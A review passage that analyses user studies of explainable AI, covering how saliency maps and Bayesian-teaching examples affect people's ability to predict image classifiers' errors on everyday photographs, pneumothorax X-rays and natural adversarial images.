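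The AI was right on 50 trials and wrong on 100. To cover a wide range of its behaviour, the researchers chose 25 categories on which it did very well, 25 on which it did badly, and 50 that it tended to confuse with categories like these. When the AI was wrong, the options were the true category and the AI's mistaken one. When it was right, the options were the true category and one that the AI often confused with the true one.

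The 15 groups differed in what else they saw:

- The categories had either their real names or the names "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw no examples, helpful examples or random examples.
- They saw no saliency maps, maps drawn as a colour overlay, or maps that blurred the unimportant parts of each image.

The researchers left out the three combinations with neither real names nor examples, because participants in them could only have guessed. The two kinds of map had very similar effects, so the researchers combined them in the main analyses.

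### What a full explanation changed

The main comparison is between 76 people who saw only the photograph and the two category names, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. For reference, the table adds three imaginary participants: the guesser, the projector and the pessimist. Yang and colleagues describe the first two, and the pessimist's scores are calculated the same way.

| Participant | Sensitivity (AI right) | Specificity (AI wrong) | Overall fidelity |
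|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85.3% | 32.5% | 49.8% |
| Full explanation | 78.9% | 44.0% | 55.0% |
| Guesser, who picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Projector, who knows every picture and assumes the AI agrees | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Pessimist, who knows every picture and assumes the AI is wrong | 0% | 100% | 67% |

With the full explanation, participants made about eight more correct predictions out of 150 on average. They anticipated about eleven more of the AI's 100 errors but about three fewer of its 50 correct answers. The gain in overall fidelity was highly significant (p < .0001), but it only raised fidelity from chance to 55%, and participants still predicted fewer than half of the AI's errors. The effect also varied between people, as scores were much more spread out in the explanation group than in the control group.

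Because two thirds of the trials were errors, a participant who always predicted a mistake would have scored 67%. Anything that makes people more suspicious of the AI will therefore raise their overall fidelity, even if it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong. The regression coefficients that Yang and colleagues report suggest that much of the explanation's effect came from this added suspicion. The explanation multiplied the odds that participants would predict a mistake by about 1.6 when the AI was wrong and by about 1.5 when it was right.

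In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, regardless of any bias toward one answer. Calculated from the published averages, d′ was about 0.60 without an explanation and 0.65 with one, where zero means no ability to tell them apart. On this rough calculation, the explanation made people expect more mistakes but hardly improved their ability to identify which labels were mistaken. A plain warning that the robot was wrong on two trials out of three might have had a similar effect, but no group received one.

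### Do people project their own beliefs?

Yang and colleagues interpret the control group's scores as belief projection. These participants matched the AI on 85% of the photographs it got right and 33% of those it got wrong. These scores are closer to the projector's in the table than to the guesser's.

Their second piece of evidence is familiarity. If people project their own judgments onto the AI, they should expect it to do well on pictures they find easy. Seven raters said for each trial whether they could match the two category names to the images. A barn and a flagpole are easy to tell apart, for example, while a Yorkshire terrier and a silky terrier are hard for anyone who doesn't know dogs. When the AI was right, participants' odds of predicting its label were about three times as high for pairs that every rater found familiar as for pairs that none did, but only about 0.4 times as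 high when the AI was wrong.

Both findings could also be explained by participants believing that AI is very accurate, without thinking that it resembles them. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate how well AI agents perform relative to themselves. A participant with this belief would try to choose the correct label, just as a projector would. On unfamiliar pairs they would not know which label was correct and would have to guess, which would also produce the familiarity effect. Separating the two explanations requires cases where people confidently disagree with the correct answer, or where no correct answer exists. Yang and colleagues had neither kind of case, and they used the true label as a substitute for asking participants what they thought the photographs showed.

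He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) fill part of this gap in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They gave 300 people economic choices that depend on taste, such as how much money to risk or to share with a stranger. Participants made the choices themselves and then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user, with a bonus for accuracy. With 100 tokens to share, they gave away 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32, but it gave away 49. Participants' predictions followed their own tastes. Someone who gave ten tokens more than the average participant predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about three and a half tokens more than the average prediction.

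Generous people expect AI to be generous and selfish people expect it to be selfish, which a general belief that AI is accurate can't easily explain. Participants' choices also predicted what they expected in a sharing problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Frequent AI users projected their own choices onto AI about as much as others did. In a follow-up, 300 new participants projected onto other humans to a similar degree, so projection is probably a general way of predicting unfamiliar minds.

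Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found an effect close to the familiarity effect. People judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for humans, so they infer too much from a failure on a task that people find easy. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) had already argued that users expect image classifiers to work like human minds and are surprised when they don't. Together, these papers make belief projection a likely cause of the control group's scores, although the 2021 experiment alone could not establish this.

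### The separate effects of maps and examples

The full explanation combined maps with examples, but the other groups make it possible to compare the parts. The table shows how much each part multiplied participants' odds of predicting the AI's label, according to Yang and colleagues' regressions on all the relevant groups.

| Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
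| Saliency maps against no maps | 0.57 | 1.54 |
| Any examples against no examples | 0.88 (not significant) | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Helpful examples against random examples | 2.16 | 1.06 (not significant) |

Only the maps helped people anticipate errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps showed when the AI had relied on an unsuitable part of the picture, such as the weathervane on the barn, or on a feature shared by both categories, such as the thin metal strips found on both electric fans and buckles. But the maps also made people doubt correct answers, and measured in odds, this harm was slightly larger than the benefit.

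Helpful examples did better than random ones only when the AI was right. The random sets included many examples that pointed to the other label, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from good examples helping and how much from bad ones misleading. Helpful and random examples taken together made no significant difference compared with no examples. The gain in specificity in the headline result therefore probably came from the maps, which involve no model of a human viewer, rather than from the examples, whose selection was the main test of the method.

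Maps and examples both weakened the effect of familiarity, which Yang and colleagues regard as their most compelling evidence that explanations reduce belief projection. With maps, participants more often expected the AI to make mistakes on pictures they found easy themselves. General suspicion of the AI would have the same effect, because people can predict a wrong label on purpose only when they know the right one. The examples had a more specific benefit, raising fidelity when the AI was right about an unfamiliar category, perhaps because people who could not picture a silky terrier could now see two.

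The result for maps fits a wider pattern reported in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps. In tasks where people had to predict or judge the AI, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong. When it was right, they often made no difference or did harm. Maps did not always help with errors, however. For example, if a classifier confused two similar species of fox, maps did not help people predict which one it would choose. A map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not how it used them, and two similar animals will often produce the same map. Maps are more useful when the classifier has relied on the wrong part of the image.

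Müller's review also includes evidence that maps don't always make people suspicious. In several studies where people classified images with the AI's help, maps made them more likely to accept its answer, even when it was wrong.

### How well the learner model predicted people

Yang and colleagues present two kinds of evidence that their learner model resembled the participants. The first is that, when the AI was right, participants in the control group chose the correct label more often in categories where the network was more accurate. This supports using ResNet-50's features to describe the pictures, but it is not evidence of how people learn from examples, because the control group saw none.

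Among the 419 participants who saw examples, simulated fidelity predicted human fidelity when the AI was right (p < .0001), even after the researchers allowed for category difficulty. It did not significantly predict human fidelity when the AI was wrong (p = .89).

This test is more convincing than the pooled correlation in the study of faces, because the researchers spread simulated fidelity evenly and kept it independent of category difficulty. However, it did not compare different examples on exactly the same trials, since the helpful and random groups each had their own set of 150 trials and the category pairs in the two sets did not fully match.

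Even when the AI was right, the examples influenced people much less than they influenced the learner model. Replacing a set of examples certain to lead the learner model away from the AI's answer with a set certain to lead it to that answer would only about double a participant's odds of matching the AI.

The failure on errors is more serious, since anticipating errors was the main purpose of the explanations. Yang and colleagues conclude that incorrect judgements are harder to teach. One possible reason is that the formula for simulated fidelity contains no prior preference for either label, so the learner model starts out undecided between "barn" and "flagpole" and relies entirely on the four examples. Real participants could see that the picture showed a barn, and most of them started out strongly expecting the AI to say so. The learner model did not include this belief projection, which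 the explanations were meant to correct.

A prior of this kind is easy to add to the learner model. A set of examples at the threshold of 0.8 multiplies the learner's odds on the AI's label by four. When the AI was wrong, the control group gave its label an average probability of 0.325. Viewers who started there and learned from the examples exactly as the model does would end at about 0.66, but the participants who saw helpful examples and maps reached only 0.44. The comparison is rough, because the control average may include many trials on which people were certain and no example could have changed their minds. Still, it suggests that the learner model left out people's initial expectations and overestimated how much they would learn from four pictures.

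### Which examples people preferred

In a second study, Yang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise helpful examples. They showed 74 participants a photograph, its category, and two pairs of examples from that category, and asked which pair had influenced the AI's classification more. Half of the participants chose between helpful pairs and random pairs, which in this study were truly random samples from the category. The other half chose between helpful pairs and unhelpful pairs, whose simulated fidelity was below 0.2.

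Participants picked the helpful pair over the random pair 53% of the time (p = .002) and over the unhelpful pair 64% of the time (p < .0001). Over the study's 67 photographs, that is about two more choices of the helpful pair than guessing would produce against the random pair, and nine or ten more against the unhelpful pair. The preference was stronger for unfamiliar categories.

As in the study of faces, the method was better at identifying bad examples than at finding ones that clearly beat an arbitrary selection. The selection rule also favours examples that resemble the target photograph, so participants asked what influenced a classification may have preferred a pair simply because it looked more like the target. A preference is also weak evidence of understanding. Müller notes that people often rate explanations highly even when the explanations do not improve their performance.

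### If the AI made fewer mistakes

Few people would use a classifier that is wrong two times out of three, so it matters how the headline result would change with a better one. Overall fidelity is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how often the AI is right and wrong. If the AI errs on a share e of cases, the published averages imply that the full explanation changes overall fidelity, in percentage points, by

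$$11.4\,e - 6.4\,(1 - e)$$

The first term is the gain on errors and the second is the loss on correct answers. They balance when e is about 0.36, so the explanation would raise overall fidelity only if the AI erred on more than about 36% of cases.

| Share of cases the AI gets wrong | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 75% |
| 25% | 72% | 70% |
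| 36% | 66% | 66% |
| 47% (the PLDA version on all 1,000 categories) | 60% | 62% |
| 67% (the experiment) | 50% | 56% |

These figures are calculated from the published averages, not measured, on the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every error rate. That assumption is reasonable for participants like these, who received no feedback and could not find out how often the AI was wrong. People who work with a system for months would learn roughly how reliable it is and might adjust their judgments.

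Overall fidelity weights both kinds of mistake equally, but the researchers have reasons to care more about the AI's errors. Yang and colleagues argue that people need to scrutinise AI decisions to audit and improve them, and that some laws require this scrutiny. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* adds that human oversight works only if people can predict when the AI is likely to be wrong.

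How far this applies depends on what the overseer can see. Someone who sees the label "flagpole" on a photograph of a barn can spot the mistake without an explanation. Predicting errors matters more when people have to decide in advance whether to rely on the AI. Using a mathematical model, He and colleagues show that projection then leads people to hand over too many decisions to the AI.

With an AI that errs on 10% of cases, the full explanation would help people anticipate about 11 more errors in every 1,000 cases, but would also lead them to doubt about 57 more correct answers. The trade is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least five times as much harm as doubting a correct answer.

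## Explaining pneumothorax diagnoses to radiologists (2021)

Radiologists sometimes have to judge an AI's reading of an image they find hard to read. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) used Bayesian teaching to explain an AI's diagnoses of pneumothorax to eight people with medical training. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and part or all of the lung collapses. The only sign on a chest X-ray may be a thin line where the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, so trained readers can miss it.

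The explanations combined examples with saliency maps because each had helped in a different way in the experiment with everyday photographs. The new study tested whether participants could predict the AI's diagnoses and whether they would approve the AI for cases it handled well and reject it for cases it handled badly.

### From pixel scores to a diagnosis

The target model was built on AlbuNet, a neural network that had learned from X-rays on which radiologists had marked the areas of pneumothorax. AlbuNet gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the pixel belongs to such an area. A separate rule turns the scores into a diagnosis. In its original form, the rule reported pneumothorax if more than a certain number of pixels scored above a certain value. That gives only a yes or a no, and the teaching rule needs probabilities, so Folke and colleagues replaced the two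 sharp cut-offs with gradual ones:

$$P(\text{pneumothorax} \mid x, \theta) = \max_j \; \sigma(w_1 x_{j1} - b_1)\,\sigma(w_2 x_{j2} - b_2)$$

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For pixel j, $x_{j1}$ is the AlbuNet score, and $x_{j2}$ grows with the number of pixels in the image that score above 0.05 and with pixel j's rank among them. The four parameters in θ set the position and sharpness of the two thresholds. The paper's printed formula takes a product over pixels, but the paper describes taking the maximum. This version diagnosed 90% of X-rays correctly, compared with 86% for the original.

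Within an image, the pixel with the highest score also has the highest rank. If both weights are positive, the formula always picks that pixel, so the diagnosis depends only on the highest score and how much of the image scores above 0.05. The table shows three invented X-rays, with the thresholds at a score of 0.5 and at 1% of the image ($w_1$ = 20, $b_1$ = 10, $w_2$ = 200, $b_2$ = 2).

| X-ray | Highest pixel score | Share of pixels above 0.05 | Probability of pneumothorax |
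|---|---|---|---|
| Large bright patch | 0.9 | 3% | 0.98 |
| Small bright patch | 0.9 | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| Large faint patch | 0.3 | 3% | 0.02 |

### A learner who refits the thresholds to four X-rays

The learner model uses the same pixel scores and formula as the target model, but it isn't given the four parameters and has to fit them to a teaching set of four X-rays. Each set contains a true positive (the AI correctly reported pneumothorax), a true negative (it correctly reported none), a false positive (a false alarm) and a false negative (a miss). The learner model fits the AI's labels rather than the true diagnoses, so it treats the true and false positives as "present" and the true and false negatives as "absent".

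For each target X-ray, the researchers drew 10,000 of these sets at random, fitted the learner model to each one and had it diagnose the target. They then chose at random among the sets that led the learner model to give the AI's diagnosis a probability within one millionth of 1.

This test is less strict than it sounds, because a learner of this kind becomes certain very easily. Suppose that only the highest pixel score matters, and that the AI labelled X-rays scoring 0.6 and 0.9 "present" and those scoring 0.1 and 0.4 "absent". Any cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 fits all four labels. Fitting by maximum likelihood places the cut-off near 0.5 and keeps making it sharper, because each increase in sharpness fits the labels slightly better. With enough fitting, the learner becomes almost certain that the AI will label a target scoring 0.55 "present".

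A Bayesian learner would retain every cut-off that fits. The table compares the two learners on that target, assuming that the Bayesian learner considers these cut-offs equally likely.

| Scores the AI called "absent" | Scores the AI called "present" | Fitted learner's belief in "present" at 0.55 | Bayesian learner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.95 | almost 1 | 0.56 |

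The fitted learner gives both sets a perfect score, although the top one narrows down the location of the cut-off much more. Unlike the PLDA learners in the earlier studies, this learner does not track its uncertainty. The selection therefore mostly separated sets that put the target on the right side of the cut-off from sets that put it on the wrong side, and it could do little to rank the sets that passed.

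The learner model also assumes that a radiologist represents an X-ray by AlbuNet's scores and knows that the AI's judgment depends on the brightness and extent of the highlighted area. This is more realistic than the equivalent assumption in the study of faces, because participants in this study saw a map of the scores for every example and for the target. Like the learner model for photographs, this one leaves out belief projection, although a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung will probably expect the AI to detect it too.

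The learner model also doesn't represent how often the AI is wrong. Two of the four examples in every set were errors, although the AI was correct about 90% of the time. A viewer who took the examples as typical would conclude that the AI was wrong half the time. It was wrong on half of the X-rays in the experiment, but in a clinic the same explanations could make radiologists far too suspicious of it.

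### The experiment

The participants were a medical student and seven radiology residents, one from New York and six from London. The residents had worked as radiologists for three years on average. Everyone completed three blocks of eight trials online. In each block, the target X-rays included two true positives, two true negatives, two false positives and two false negatives.

The first block tested prediction. Each trial had five steps:

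1. The participant diagnosed the target on a scale from certain absence to certain presence, with no time limit.
2. They viewed the four examples one at a time, each with its true diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis and probability, and a saliency map.
3. They saw the AI's saliency map for the target.
4. They predicted the AI's diagnosis on a similar scale, with their own diagnosis and small copies of the examples still on the screen.
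5. They found out how accurate their prediction was.

The other two blocks tested what the researchers call certification. Participants now saw the AI's diagnosis of the target and said whether they would certify the AI for similar images, and why. One block showed the target's saliency map and four examples with maps, and the other showed only the target's map. The researchers paired X-rays that looked alike and gave each participant one X-ray from each pair in each block.

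### Predicting the AI's diagnosis

Participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis on 6 of the 8 trials on average, and all scored between 5 and 7. A participant who diagnosed every case correctly and assumed the AI did too would have scored 4. The table compares these scores with the expected scores for other strategies.

| Strategy | AI right (4 trials) | AI wrong (4 trials) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
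| Guess | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Project a perfect diagnosis | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Project, but share a quarter of the AI's mistakes | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Project, but share half of the AI's mistakes | 4 | 2 | 6 |

A score of 6 is therefore less impressive than it looks if radiologists and the AI find the same X-rays misleading. On the 100-point scale, participants rated pneumothorax only about 21 points more likely when it was present than when it was absent (95% credible interval 8 to 34). They also seem to have shared some of the AI's mistakes. On 16 of the 64 certification trials on which the AI was wrong, participants certified it because they agreed with its diagnosis, although seeing that diagnosis may have swayed them.

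Folke and colleagues tested whether participants were simply assuming that the AI would agree with their own diagnosis. They fitted a regression that included each participant's own diagnosis, and adding the AI's actual diagnosis clearly improved how well it accounted for participants' predictions. Participants had therefore learned something about the AI beyond their own opinion of the X-ray.

What participants learned depended on the AI's answer. Their predictions were unrelated to their own diagnoses when the AI reported no pneumothorax, so there was no sign of belief projection, but followed their diagnoses when it reported pneumothorax. In a regression, participants who were certain that an X-ray showed no pneumothorax gave predictions only about 12 points higher when the AI reported one than when it did not, and the interval for that difference (−2 to 27) includes zero. The difference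 was about 31 points for undecided participants and 49 points for those certain that pneumothorax was present. The explanations thus did least to reveal the AI's false alarms to radiologists who were sure there was no pneumothorax.

The paper interprets this pattern instead as a sign that participants relied on their own diagnoses when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. However, the regression compared the AI's positive and negative diagnoses, and half of each were wrong. One possible reason for the difference between positive and negative diagnoses is that a dark map is easy to read as "absent", while viewers must judge whether a bright patch is bright and large enough to indicate a pneumothorax.

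No participants made predictions without an explanation, so the study can't show how much the explanations added. Participants also received feedback after every trial, and could have learned a good deal about the AI from that alone. By the last trial, they had seen 32 examples, half of them errors, and had received feedback on seven earlier predictions.

The saliency map is a bigger problem because the map of the target displayed the pixel scores from which the AI calculated its diagnosis. In the experiment with photographs, the maps left people to work out the label themselves. Here, a participant who answered "present" whenever the map showed a large bright patch would have been applying a rough version of the AI's rule, and would have needed examples only to learn how large and bright the patch had to be. The prediction block always showed the map and the examples together, so there is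 no way to tell whether the examples helped participants learn this.

The map is accurate about the last step of the diagnosis, but it doesn't explain why AlbuNet scored a region highly. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, notes that some pneumothorax classifiers have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. If AlbuNet had responded to a drain, the map would show a bright patch without showing that the network had used a sign of treatment to detect the disease.

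The study provides little evidence about the learner model. After seeing the chosen examples, the learner model agreed with the AI almost every time, whereas participants agreed with it 75% of the time, even with the maps and feedback to help them. Every teaching set had a simulated fidelity of almost 1, so the researchers could not check whether people did better with sets that had higher simulated fidelity. No participants saw randomly chosen examples.

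### Certifying the AI

Participants certified the AI in 46 of the 64 trials when it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 when it was wrong (39%). Using a regression that accounts for differences in participants' willingness to certify, the researchers estimated that the odds of certification were about 5.1 times higher when the AI was right (95% credible interval 2.2 to 10.7). They describe this as appropriate trust.

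A radiologist could produce the same pattern without any explanation, by comparing the AI's diagnosis with their own. The participants seem to have mostly done this. The researchers asked six of them whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis before they justified their decision. In 88 of their 96 decisions, those six certified the AI when they agreed with it and declined to when they disagreed. They certified it despite disagreeing in three cases, and declined to despite agreeing in five. The difference between 72% and 39% therefore reflects how well the participants could diagnose pneumothorax more than how well they understood the AI.

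The eight exceptions are the best evidence that the explanations affected anyone's reasoning. Some participants wrote that the AI had the right overall answer but had misjudged another part of the lung. Others had noticed that it did badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had been operated on, and would not certify it for similar images even though it was right about the current one. These comments show radiologists using the explanations to think about how the AI might behave on other patients, but only a few participants made such comments.

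Adding examples to the target image's saliency map made no reliable difference to certification. This is a poor test of the examples, because the researchers had chosen them to teach the AI's diagnosis of the target image, and participants were already shown that diagnosis in these blocks. Participants instead had to judge how reliable the AI would be on similar images. To teach this with Bayesian teaching, a designer would make that reliability the target inference and choose examples that lead the learner model to estimate it accurately.

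If these certification rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, radiologists reviewing 1,000 X-rays would withhold certification on 61 of its 100 errors and about 253 of its 900 correct diagnoses, or about four correct diagnoses for every error caught.

Folke and colleagues say the study's main limitations are that it had few participants and covered only one disease and one type of image. They wrote that they were looking for more participants and designing versions for other conditions, such as melanoma and breast cancer, and for CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. As of December 2026, none of these extensions appears to have been published. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images.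 Bayesian teaching is not among the 33 methods they list. However, they also missed the 2021 study, so they could have missed a successor.

### Later studies with clinicians

Other researchers have since compared an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus an explanation, which the pneumothorax study did not do. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The AI was a prototype network, which judges an image by how closely its parts resemble parts of training images. Participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the AI's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation made up of matching training images and heatmaps.

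The AI's estimates reduced the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days (p = .008). The explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this change was not significant (p = .6). The researchers used a test that assumes different people took part in each stage. A paired test, calculated from the published change for each participant, gives p of about .35, which is also not significant. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order, even this small improvement may have come from practice.

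The effect varied widely between participants. With the explanations, six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One said that the explanations had increased their trust and understanding. Another could not see why some of the examples, which were the training images that had most influenced the network, came from fetuses of completely different ages. Bayesian teaching would reject examples that led its learner model to the wrong age. Its examples might be easier to follow, but they would not necessarily be the ones that the network had relied on.

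This is one of at least two studies in which clinicians used prototype explanations to read medical images, though the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) calls it the only one. In the other, reported in *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the AI's prediction alone, with scores for features of the nodule, or with both the scores and prototype images. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so they did not help the radiologists tell good predictions from bad ones.

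The results for saliency maps are mixed as well. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. The AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were mistakes. In a 2025 study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone.

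*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much larger benefit, but its design is weak. Three radiologists read 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. The gain could have come from reading the same scans twice, or from the heatmaps showing where the AI suspected a tumour, rather than from understanding the AI.

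Whether an explanation helps may depend on its own accuracy as well as the AI's. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations improved people's performance when their accuracy matched the AI's, and harmed it when, for example, an explanation full of errors accompanied a correct answer. Explanations also don't reliably protect people against wrong answers. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several types of explanation, and half of the physicians trusted false diagnoses.

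Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations have produced the most consistently positive results. They count 11 such studies, including studies of similar past cases and of counterfactuals, which are images altered until the AI changes its answer. In one study, showing 16 participants similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, ten participants became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI after they saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. In the largest study, 118 participants preferred counterfactuals to saliency maps, but they were not medical experts. The evidence that examples help clinicians therefore rests on small groups, as does the evidence for software that retrieves similar scans without explaining an AI's decision. In *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists*, trainees diagnosed 53.6%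 of lung disease cases correctly with the software and 35.7% without it, but the study was too small to rule out chance (p = .30).

None of the clinician studies described here selected explanations with an explicit model of how the clinician would learn from them. They used the images or regions that mattered most to the network, or cases that looked similar. Nicolson and colleagues found that neither age, clinical experience nor earlier opinions of AI predicted who would benefit from the explanations, so a single learner model might fit many clinicians badly. *I-CEE* (2023), which did not involve medical images, suggests an alternative. Its version of Bayesian teaching trained the learner model on labels that users had given to images, so the model could reflect what they already knew.

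## Whether examples and saliency maps add up on photographs that mislead classifiers (2021)

In the experiment with everyday photographs, saliency maps helped people anticipate the AI's errors, and helpful examples raised fidelity when the AI was right. If the two kinds of explanation help in different cases, people who see both should do better than people who see only one. Tomas Folke and four colleagues tested this in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*.

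An adversarial image is easy for people to classify but makes a classifier confidently wrong. Attackers can produce such images by altering pixels, but some unaltered photographs, called natural adversarial images, have the same effect. The researchers expected these photographs to be harder for people to anticipate, because people can often see the distortion in an altered image. They also hoped the photographs would show users how an AI can fail on images unlike its training data.

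### Photographs, maps and examples

The target model was the original ResNet-50, without the PLDA layer. The researchers picked 30 categories, ranging from ones the model handled well to ones it handled badly, and used three photographs from each: an ordinary one it classified correctly, an ordinary one it misclassified, and a natural adversarial one it misclassified. For example, the model labelled an ordinary photograph of an accordion "vacuum" and an adversarial one "breastplate". In a two-choice task, 160 people predicted the model's labels. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 40: one saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw examples, and one saw both maps and examples.

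The maps came from the same random-mask method as in the earlier study, but this time they explained the same network whose labels people had to predict. The learner model again used ResNet-50's features, with Bayesian logistic regression in place of PLDA. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. The Bayesian version keeps a range of plausible weights W and averages over them:

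$$P_L(c \mid D, x) = \int P(c \mid x, W)\,p(W \mid D)\,dW$$

Here x is the target photograph, c is the AI's label and D is a teaching set with two examples from each category. For each photograph, the researchers sampled 200 candidate sets and used the first one that gave the AI's label a probability above 0.8. No set met this threshold for one ordinary error, which left 89 trials.

Unlike the PLDA learner, this one started with weights trained on all of ImageNet, so it could already distinguish the two categories, much as the AI did. If the AI had labelled an accordion "breastplate", this learner would usually favour "breastplate" too before it was given any examples, whereas most people would favour "accordion".

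This could let poor examples through. Suppose four examples lower the learner model's probability for "breastplate" from 0.90 to 0.82. The set passes the threshold, even though it has roughly halved the odds of "breastplate". If the examples changed a person's odds by the same factor, someone who started at 0.26 would end at 0.15, further from the AI's answer. The paper does not report how much the examples changed the learner model's predictions, so it is unclear how often this happened.

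### What each explanation changed

The paper reports its results as regression coefficients. Converted into probabilities, they give the following fidelity for a typical participant and category.

| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong, ordinary photograph | AI wrong, adversarial photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Maps and examples | 88% | 39% | 47% |

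Without an explanation, people correctly predicted adversarial errors about as often as ordinary ones. For adversarial errors, saliency maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 2.7 and examples by about 1.6 (p < .001 for both). Maps helped less with ordinary errors (p < .05), perhaps because the network more often relies on strange features when an adversarial photograph misleads it.

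The paper describes the benefit of saliency maps on adversarial images as about four times that of examples. In log-odds, the scale of the regression, the benefit of maps is only about twice as large when each explanation is shown alone. It is nearly four times as large when each effect is averaged over people who did and did not see the other explanation.

The effects of examples and saliency maps did not fully add up. If they had, fidelity on adversarial photographs would have been about 60%, but it was 47% (p < .01 for the shortfall). People who saw both did better on errors than people who saw only examples, but slightly worse than people who saw only maps. One possible reason is that both explanations work partly by making people suspicious, so the second has less to add. Another is that people who saw both had many more pictures to study. The experiment cannot distinguish between these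 two reasons.

All the explanations also made people doubt correct labels. By the estimates in the table, maps helped a typical participant anticipate about twelve more of the classifier's 59 errors but led them to misjudge about one more of its 30 correct answers. Examples helped them anticipate about four more errors but led them to misjudge about three more correct answers.

The difference is clearer in d′, which excludes general suspicion. For adversarial photographs, d′ calculated from the table is 1.27 without an explanation, 1.58 with maps, 0.82 with examples and 1.09 with both. Examples made people more suspicious but worse at telling which labels to suspect. The fall with examples is large compared with the published standard errors, but the rise with maps is not. Those standard errors are probably too small because the regression did not account for differences in how suspicious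 participants were.

The same estimates imply that if half of the AI's errors were adversarial, as in the experiment, the AI would have to be wrong in more than about 12% of cases for maps to raise overall fidelity, 55% for examples and 36% for both. The 36% figure matches the one calculated earlier for the full explanation in the study of everyday photographs.

### Why examples helped with errors this time

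Yang and colleagues found that examples had almost no effect on errors, but they did not use adversarial photographs. The fairer comparison is therefore with ordinary errors in the new study, where examples alone multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 1.25. The paper does not test this effect separately, and it may be due to chance.

The rest of the gap could come from how the earlier study averaged its groups. It compared everyone who saw examples with everyone who did not, and about two thirds of those participants also saw maps. In the new study, examples helped only people without maps. Averaging the new study's results for ordinary errors in the same proportions gives a multiplier of about 0.95, which is also close to no effect, so the two studies may agree about examples.

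The earlier average included the random examples, but their inclusion explains little, because helpful examples did not do significantly better than random ones on errors. Half of the people who saw examples had no real category names, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

The studies differ more when the AI was right. Examples had no significant effect on those trials in the earlier study, but in the new one they cut the odds of a correct prediction to about a fifth. This could be because the new learner model already gave the same label as the AI and so did not need examples that supported it. The wrong option on these trials was also the category that the AI most often confused with the right one, so examples of it may have looked plausible.

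No group saw randomly chosen examples, so the study cannot show whether the selection method mattered. Any two photographs from each category might have had the same effect.

### Saliency maps in other studies

Maps often fail to help. Müller's review covers 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, with some studies counted more than once because their results varied between conditions. Müller also cites two studies from outside the Rutgers group that support the finding that maps help mainly with errors. In one, by Alipour and colleagues, people judged an AI that answered questions about images. In the other, by Balayn and colleagues, developers looked for faults in image classifiers.

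By contrast, every study in the review that combined saliency maps with information about what the AI had recognised found the combination more useful than maps alone. In some of these studies, people saw images similar to the part that the map highlighted, which helped them interpret the map. The examples in the adversarial study illustrated whole categories and did not explain what the AI had seen in the highlighted area. Müller also warns that researchers often design such comparisons to show off a new method.

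The adversarial study had no group with meaningless maps, so the maps might simply have made people look more carefully. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experimental evidence against this. Participants studied five images, with or without explanations, and then predicted a classifier's output for seven new ones. Their predictions were worse after uninformative explanations than after none.

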